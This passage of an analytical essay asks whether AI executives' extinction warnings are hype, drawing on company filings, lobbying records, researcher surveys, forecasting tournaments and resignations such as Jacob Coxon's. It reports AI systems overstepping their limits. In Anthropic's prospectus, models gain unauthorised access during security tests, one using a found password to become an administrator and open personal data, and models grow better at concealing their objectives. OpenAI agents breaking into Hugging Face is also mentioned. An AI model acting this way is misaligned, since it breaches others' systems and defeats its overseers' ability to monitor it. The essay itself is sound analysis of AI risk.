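| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public |
| September 2026 | Altman calls a 10 percent risk of extinction "unacceptable" | OpenAI ruled out a share sale in 2026 |

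The first two rows count against the sales-pitch explanation. Both men were raising billions in the autumn of 2024, and both chose to talk about cures and prosperity. The rows from 2025 and 2026 fit it better. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public for the first time, known as an initial public offering (IPO). Later that month Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complaining that governments move too slowly for AI.

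The test is weak, though, because these companies are nearly always raising money. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* describes a $122 billion funding round at OpenAI and a $65 billion one at Anthropic, both in the first half of 2026. Almost any statement by either chief executive will fall close to a deal. The warnings of September 2026 also had more obvious causes than the IPO. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving as his reasons the break-in and the growing ability of AI to build its successors. A cynic could say he was containing the damage from Coxon's resignation, but that is a different motive from selling shares.

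Altman's decision to put off OpenAI's IPO may not have been much of a sacrifice. He told *Fortune* that it was an "ill-advised moment" to go public given everything happening with safety. He also said he did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate of extinction risk such as 10 percent, but that companies and governments should act as though the risk were intolerable, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026). Yet OpenAI's finance chief had already told staff in August that a listing was likely in 2027, or sooner if business kept picking up (The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026)), and the company was reportedly considering a delay as early as June, when shares in the newly listed SpaceX were falling. OpenAI probably gave up more later that September, when it held back a new model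 that had done poorly in safety tests.

Another reply is that companies needed the warnings only in their early years. Lovely himself writes that if AI companies ever needed fears of doomsday to attract investors and engineers, they no longer do. On this account, Altman warned while he needed idealistic recruits and stopped once he had a product. The recruiting part is believable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits came because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. According to The State of AI, Coxon also joined because of the company's reputation for safety. But the account doesn't explain why the warnings came back in 2026, when both companies were richer than ever. A critic can add that they were by then trying to attract stock-market investors.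 The theory would then predict warnings from a poor company, cheerfulness from a growing one and warnings again from a rich one, which means it has been fitted to the facts afterwards.

### Laws and elections

Lobbying is a better test than speeches, because a company that lobbies has to take a position on a specific proposal. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was the first serious attempt in the United States to pass binding safety rules for the most powerful AI models. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill.

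OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to use regulation to keep out competitors. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. In 2025, with such an agency no closer, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Critics who say that vague calls for regulation require no sacrifice have a good case here, since he opposed the kind of strict rules he had asked for once somebody wrote them.

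Two weaker state laws followed. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that follow federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not keep small competitors out. But supporting laws like these costs large developers little. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every two hours in 2025.

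Campaign money shows the same split between the companies. Leading the Future, a group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included Andreessen's firm and, as a private donor, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and the pro-safety groups did well. A large part of the industry therefore spent money opposing regulation, which does not fit the claim that the industry wanted to frighten voters into demanding strict rules.

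Critics can fairly fault Anthropic for a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already there. Under Anthropic's draft, the outside evaluators who test models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, and that Amodei opposed broad federal override of state law in his November essay.

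The leaked draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. It looks more like the behaviour Kayser-Bril complains of, in which a company warns of catastrophe and then asks for rules it finds acceptable. It does not look like the work of Andreessen's bootleggers, who would want rules that are hard for others to meet. The draft was also an opening proposal to a Congress that might have passed nothing, so it doesn't show how strict a law Anthropic would accept.

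Anthropic's warnings have not won it much official favour either. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By June the government's power to shut the company down had become a problem for its share sale, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. The dispute with the Pentagon is weak evidence here because it was not about extinction, but a company intent on pleasing its regulators would probably have avoided it.

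### Warnings under legal liability

In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and added that people inside the company share the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out some less familiar admissions. The company says its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. It also says the models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

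If Amodei exaggerates on a podcast, he risks some embarrassment. But American law lets investors sue over a false statement or an important omission in the registration documents for a share sale, including the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI emphasizes this difference. It argues that talk of existential risk had for years been an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from competitors, whereas the prospectus is a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy shares.

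But a company faces far more legal risk from leaving out a danger than from warning of one that never arrives, because shareholders who lose money can sue over the omission. Lawyers therefore include everything. Amodei had already publicly given a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome, so they could hardly have left this danger out, and the warning in the prospectus adds little to what he had said.

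Long lists of risks are also normal, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's list is still an outlier. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and says no other company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing firm, used 50,400 words, so length alone proves little. When a document OpenAI had shown investors became public in March 2026, the risks that drew attention were its dependence on Microsoft, the supply of chips and several lawsuits. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that a spokesperson called the passage on Microsoft standard legal language that had been in place for years.

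The facts in Anthropic's prospectus are stronger evidence than the forecasts because a court could establish whether they are true. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also attributes fears to its staff, and a court could establish from internal messages whether they really hold them. If the alarm were an act, putting that claim in a prospectus would be a needless legal risk.

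The warnings also probably did not make the shares easier to sell. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models give small investors every reason to ask whether these companies can grow at all. But the founders did use the danger as a selling point elsewhere in the same filing. They say in their letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that they started Anthropic in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

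### Slowing down, if everyone else does

The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic did about its fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Argentine outlet Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called this a serious measure that no other company had taken, but pointed out that letting people observe a company does not slow its development. Slowing down depended on competitors, the American government's willingness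 to relax its antitrust rules, and China.

The political scientist Dave Karpf goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei believes what he writes but is "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every proposal in the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead of its rivals and already did much of the testing it wanted to make compulsory. He doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, since they would sit among people earning several times their pay and would eventually apply for the same jobs. Amodei helps Karpf's case by promising that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

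Amodei answers the charge of convenience by arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about how dangerous ones behave. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company that slowed down alone might also hand the lead to a less careful one. That argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to keep its lead would make it too. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the plan, while President Trump rejected it and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt at monopoly (Alberto Romero, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants far more caution than Anthropic does, agrees that it sometimes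 does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

This evidence counts most strongly against the crudest version of the hype objection, that the industry spreads a fear it does not share in order to sell AI. Most of the companies with the most to sell play down the danger, and much of the industry has fought the rules that fear was supposed to bring. The evidence does not refute the narrower charge that a reputation for worrying about catastrophe is valuable to Anthropic and that its leaders know it.

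Motivated reasoning has not been ruled out either, and the events of 2026 may have strengthened the case for it. Amodei can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still conclude every time that the right response is one that does not threaten his company's business. That pattern casts more doubt on his judgment about what to do than on his estimate of the danger, because someone looking for reasons to keep building would be tempted to understate it. A handful of chief executives is too small a sample to show whether owning part of an AI company raises or lowers people's estimates of the danger.

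## Do experts with a stake in the industry give higher risk estimates?

Surveys of thousands of AI researchers allow a rough comparison, and those who work for companies are about as worried as academics, or slightly less. If money led people to exaggerate the danger, company researchers should give higher estimates. Two other differences are much larger. People who work on AI safety worry far more than other AI researchers, and skilled forecasters from outside the field worry far less than specialists.

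### Company and university researchers

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, runs the most quoted survey. In October 2023 its staff emailed everyone they could trace who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for a reply and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered, 15 percent of those reached.

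Each person was randomly given one of three versions of a question about the probability of AI catastrophe. The broadest version asked how likely progress in AI was to end in extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. The median was also 5 percent for the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10 percent for the version limited to catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. Depending on the version, 41 to 51 percent of people gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Everyone also answered a separate question about how good or bad it would be in the long run to have machines that outperform people at every task, and 38 percent put at least 10 percent on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

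In an appendix, Grace and colleagues split the answers by employer. Academics and industry staff both gave a median of 5 percent for AI catastrophe. Their medians for an extremely bad outcome were also the same, but the industry median for an extremely good outcome was a little higher, at 12.75 percent against 10. Industry staff seem slightly more hopeful than academics and no more worried. However, they were underrepresented. AI Impacts compared samples of people who had and had not replied, and found that those in industry were only 61 percent as likely to reply as researchers in general. Giving industry answers more weight would hardly change the overall median, but the industry researchers who didn't reply may think differently from those who did.

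These answers are three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, still listed its results as "coming soon". In the 2016 round, long before ChatGPT brought the industry its present wealth, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5 percent. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, while investment in AI soared, the average probability fell from 14 to 9 percent. If the industry's growing wealth were driving researchers' fears, the average should have risen. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two conferences to six venues between those rounds, but researchers from the original two answered much like the rest.

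Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, separated safety researchers from other academics but had far fewer responses. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 (10 percent) took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff.

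Industry staff were therefore the most likely to think the danger exaggerated, the opposite of what the hype objection predicts. But Field puts only 16.3 percent of respondents in industry, which would be about 18 of 111 people. The true number may be lower, because all nine of the group's published averages match what ratings from 14 people would produce. With so few people, the 0.3-point gap between industry and academia could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too wide for chance to be a likely explanation, but there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

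A much larger survey found a difference in the same direction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They did so in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 percent of those contacted. The paper's response rate of 7.6 percent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their own greatest worry (7 percent compared with 4 percent).

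The surveys don't separately test the people whom the objection is mainly about. They count anyone at any company as "industry", from OpenAI to a bank that uses machine learning to catch fraud, and none of the three papers compares people who own shares in a frontier company with people who do not. Academics may also have a stake, since some may consult for companies or hope to work for one. Equal medians could also hide opposing effects, if the most frightened researchers refuse company jobs and the jobs then raise the fears of those who take them. The surveys do make it hard to believe that people in industry fear AI, or pretend to, while academics do not.

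### What researchers worry about most

The UCL survey is better known for the answers to another question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, and about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 11 percent, followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls this a clear corrective to media hype. She adds that the share naming existential risk was similar in academia and industry, so here too the employer made little difference.

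Critics can fairly use this result against anyone who claims that AI researchers worry mostly about extinction. But it does not contradict the median of 5 percent, because what worries a person most need not be what she thinks most likely, or even likely at all. A researcher may think there is a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe and still worry most about faked videos, because they already exist and she might be able to do something about them. Another may think extinction very unlikely and still name it as her greatest worry because nothing could be worse. In the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information came top, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the same researchers' median probability of catastrophe was still at least 5 percent.

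The result also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Each person's main worry went into one of about fifty categories, so even the most common answer got only 11 percent. The team counted "alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately from existential risk, although some of those answers probably also describe an AI catastrophe. Adding all three gives at most about 8 percent, still a small minority. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague would probably have been counted under malicious use, outside that total.

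O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough, but replies that every policy on AI already relies on somebody's guess about the future. She also thinks the survey was clearly useful in one way, because it disproved the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction.

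### Forecasters with less at stake

The survey evidence that best supports the hype objection comes from superforecasters, who have little to gain from AI. They have beaten most other people at predicting events such as elections and wars, usually months or a few years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited superforecasters and specialists to a tournament on threats to humanity. It defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave this a 2.13 percent chance by 2100, about half the chance they gave a nuclear catastrophe. The AI specialists gave it 12 percent.

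The organisers hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the forecasters' skill would produce agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

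The institute then ran a smaller study to find out why. In spring 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 800, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

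Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also questioned a standing panel of experts. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 of them: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank staff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent. In 2025 this finding supported critics who thought executives were exaggerating how fast AI was improving.

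In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate as 2 percent if AI improves slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The estimate rises to 10 percent if AI improves so fast that by 2030 it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The panel was drawn mostly from outside industry, and it gave the higher estimate for AI as powerful as the companies predict.

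| Group | Year | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Worried group in the smaller study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group in the smaller study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 0.12% |
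| Expert panel, if progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 10% |

These outcomes differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. AI taking permanent control of the world without killing many people would count only in the 2023 survey of researchers, while a disaster that killed a billion people but from which humanity recovered would count only in the expert panel's estimates.

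### Why superforecasters give lower numbers

Defenders of the warnings say that superforecasters underrate AI, and some evidence supports this. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that everyone underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers all 38 questions, including some on subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons, found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting the next three years carries over to the year 2100.

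Superforecasters have also come to see AI as more important since 2022. In the first round of the panel, their most common answer was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the most common answer was the technology of the century. They think a serious AI accident is likely, but doubt that one would grow big enough to threaten humanity. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the median expert and 35 percent for the general public.

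Critics of the warnings reply that the specialists were not a neutral sample. About 42 percent of the specialists in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meet-up, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. In the smaller study, the worried participants were recommended by people in the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and funded this study. These social ties are a good reason not to treat 20 percent as what specialists in general believe, but they don't show whether the specialists owned shares in an AI company.

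A commenter on the smaller study suggested a motive other than money. If people in AI safety are right, the commenter argued, they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters lose little by admitting that their estimate was too low. This difference may well make it harder for safety researchers to change their minds. But superforecasters have a reputation for calm judgment to protect, which may make them reluctant to say that the world could end.

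The participants' own answers suggest that they disagreed mostly about how fast the world will change. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. When asked about the chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30 percent and the worried group said 40 percent. Most of the gap between their risk estimates therefore disappears over a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes.

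The two groups also drew on different precedents. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would, for example if outside testers found AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Many sceptics also considered their own risk estimates worryingly high.

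The low figures partly support the hype objection. Careful people with little to gain from AI heard the arguments at length and still thought an existential catastrophe this century very unlikely, which is a reason to doubt the highest estimates. But nothing in the study indicates that money explains the difference. A selection effect or an honest disagreement about history would explain it much better than an attempt to promote AI.

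### Who joins the field and who answers

Safety researchers are more worried than other researchers partly because worried people become safety researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9 percent for AI catastrophe, while those who had thought little about it gave 5 percent. Thinking about the danger may have persuaded them, or they may have thought about it because it already frightened them. Field's survey leaves the same question open. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to keep running. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That might help, but people who find the danger implausible also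 have little reason to read about it.

Some people have both a stake in a company and an earlier reason to worry. For example, Evan Hubinger works on safety at Anthropic, which attracts people who already take the danger seriously. To find out whether the job changed such people's views, a survey would have to ask what they believed before they were hired.

Two groups with no special tie to AI companies show how much the selection of forecasters can affect risk estimates. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at about 25 percent, roughly ten times the superforecasters' estimate for a mass killing by AI. The team admits that it recruited some members through social connections and leans somewhat towards effective altruism as a result. Skilled forecasters can evidently give high estimates, and their social ties may influence them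 more than owning shares does.

The other group was an audience of about 180 people who went to hear Nate Soares present the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of them gave before and after the event. The survey used AI Impacts' wording but told people to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded, which probably raised the numbers. The median answer was around 50 percent before the talk, ten times the researchers' figure, and around 70 percent afterwards. A quarter of the respondents worked outside science and 15 percent were retired, so a stake in AI companies cannot be what most of them had in common, but they had all chosen to attend a talk about AI catastrophe.

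People also choose whether to answer a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told people to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at everything. The question about good and bad outcomes does include that assumption, but the three questions about extinction do not. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face never replied, because she ignores requests from strangers to do more work. She suspects that junior people who get less email answer more often. She seems to be right about senior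 researchers, since those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as others.

Grace answers part of this well. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 percent finished the survey, so very few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. People who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, and they seem unlikely to have joined to spread alarm. Dietterich was not alone in refusing on principle, however. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they were declining, only 12 replied, but two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected such research to do.

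With a response rate of 15 percent, nobody can rule out a large bias. If every researcher who ignored the email would have said less than 5 percent, only about 7 percent of those invited would put the risk at 5 percent or more, instead of over half. Even in that very unlikely case, more than 1,300 published AI researchers would hold this view, far more than a handful of executives and their associates.

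Some critics distrust the survey because AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Open Philanthropy also funded the study in which the sceptics put the risk at 0.12 percent, which weakens the critics' charge because it shows that the funder does not pay only for alarming results.

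O'Donovan and colleagues also question how far anyone should trust people who sound sure. They cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued in 1998 that those nearest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step away, because they see its problems firsthand. On this view, listeners should be wary of confident executives and investors. The UCL team thinks its own results fit this pattern, but they fit only loosely, because a wide spread of worries is not the same as uncertainty and the team did not survey executives or investors for comparison. People who are less certain are also not necessarily less afraid. In the AI Impacts survey, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and many of them could not rule out catastrophe because they were uncertain.

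### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in wording can shift estimates a great deal. The tournament's organisers asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. The median answer was 5 percent when they asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace says that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. She also doubts that her respondents wrote 5 percent when they meant almost no risk, since they could have written 0 or 1 percent.

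Still, AI researchers' answers also shift with wording. Their median was higher for a catastrophe caused by loss of control (10 percent) than for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way (5 percent). Both cannot be right, because the first is one case of the second. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116. Researchers whose answers to nearly the same question differ by 69 years have not worked out a precise forecast, and their 5 percent is too rough to treat as a measurement. The comparison between academics and industry staff is more reliable, because both groups answered the same questions and the wording would have affected them in much the same way.

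## What does it show when people give up money to warn?

Leaving an AI company can cost a researcher a fortune, whereas filling in a survey costs nothing. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, because someone who did not believe the message would find it too expensive to send.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how an act can reveal a quality that others cannot see. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If weak students find the degree much harder to earn than able ones do, fewer of them will get one, so the degree is evidence of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. For an act to be evidence of sincerity in the same way, it must be a bigger sacrifice for a pretender than for a sincere person. Giving up shares in an AI company seems to meet this condition. People who expect AI to kill everyone within ten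 years have less use for the money and may feel ashamed of it, whereas people who think the danger is nonsense would be giving up money they expect to use.

American courts reason in a similar way. They usually refuse second-hand reports of what people said outside court. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to his own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the parts of a statement that hurt the speaker. If a courier admits to carrying cocaine and adds that it belongs to another man, the rule covers the admission but not the accusation. The rule concerns only what the speaker believed, and a jury can still decide that he was mistaken.

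A sacrifice is convincing if the person really lost something, knew about the loss when deciding, and did not get it back in another form. Someone who gives up shares he thinks are worthless, or leaves for a better-paid job, has shown very little.

### Hinton, Kokotajlo and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He gave up a salary, but he was 75 and said it was time to retire, and ten years earlier Google had paid $44 million for his three-person start-up. Turning against the technology he had spent his career on was probably harder than giving up the money, and he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Resigning also removed a conflict of interest, which adds some credibility to his warnings even if he gave up little money. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had good things to say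 about Google too, and that they would be more credible once he no longer worked there. He was still warning about AI in September 2026, when he called a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade "not unreasonable", according to *Prospect*.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a much bigger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He said his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned. The following month Vox published the terms and OpenAI dropped the threat, so he kept the shares. His refusal still shows that he was willing to lose them, because he decided before he knew he would keep them. But he risked them for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which a person might want out of anger at an employer as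 well as fear of extinction. He explained that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability.

Yoshua Bengio had no such shares to give up, since he is a professor in Montreal and has never held a post at a frontier company. In 2023 he moved his research from making AI more capable to making it safe. The change was still hard for him, because his warnings imply that the work that won him the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, helped to create the danger. He told the BBC that year that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He has since gained a new role as chair of an international report on AI safety for governments, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors. His testimony is valuable more because he would gain nothing from a rise in OpenAI's share price than because he made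 a sacrifice.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes a Cambridge mathematician who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked there on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". A friend once tried to persuade him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world, but he continued the work. He moved to Anthropic in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he arranged to switch to safety research a week before he quit, but could not get rid of a "feeling of impending doom".

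He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, and NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces most of the thread. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also said that executives who sounded measured in the press told him in private that they were afraid. He asked researchers still at the companies to call for different conditions, and suggested that stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

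In interviews, he was more precise about when the danger would come. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. But he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of the following year.

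The news about Coxon's shares came the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own their first shares, and that Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He knew about the loss and could have avoided it by keeping quiet for two more months. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, although nobody outside the company knows how much the shares would have been worth. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which made it easier to give up the ones in Anthropic.

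Coxon's OpenAI shares are harder to interpret than his critics assumed. If frightening people raises the value of AI companies, as the hype objection holds, then a warning from an OpenAI shareholder is self-interested. But Coxon was also asking for a ban that would probably have reduced the value of his shares, so the same warning went against his interest. Whether it helped or hurt him financially depends on whether investors thought anyone would act on it.

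Coxon answered badly when the political scientist Reich asked him at Stanford University on 9 November why he kept the shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he agreed they were "blood money", said that he liked money, and admitted that giving them up would help his credibility. He said he would donate them if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after much ridicule, he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise is weaker evidence of his beliefs than his resignation because he made it under pressure, although his answer at Stanford makes him an unlikely propagandist.

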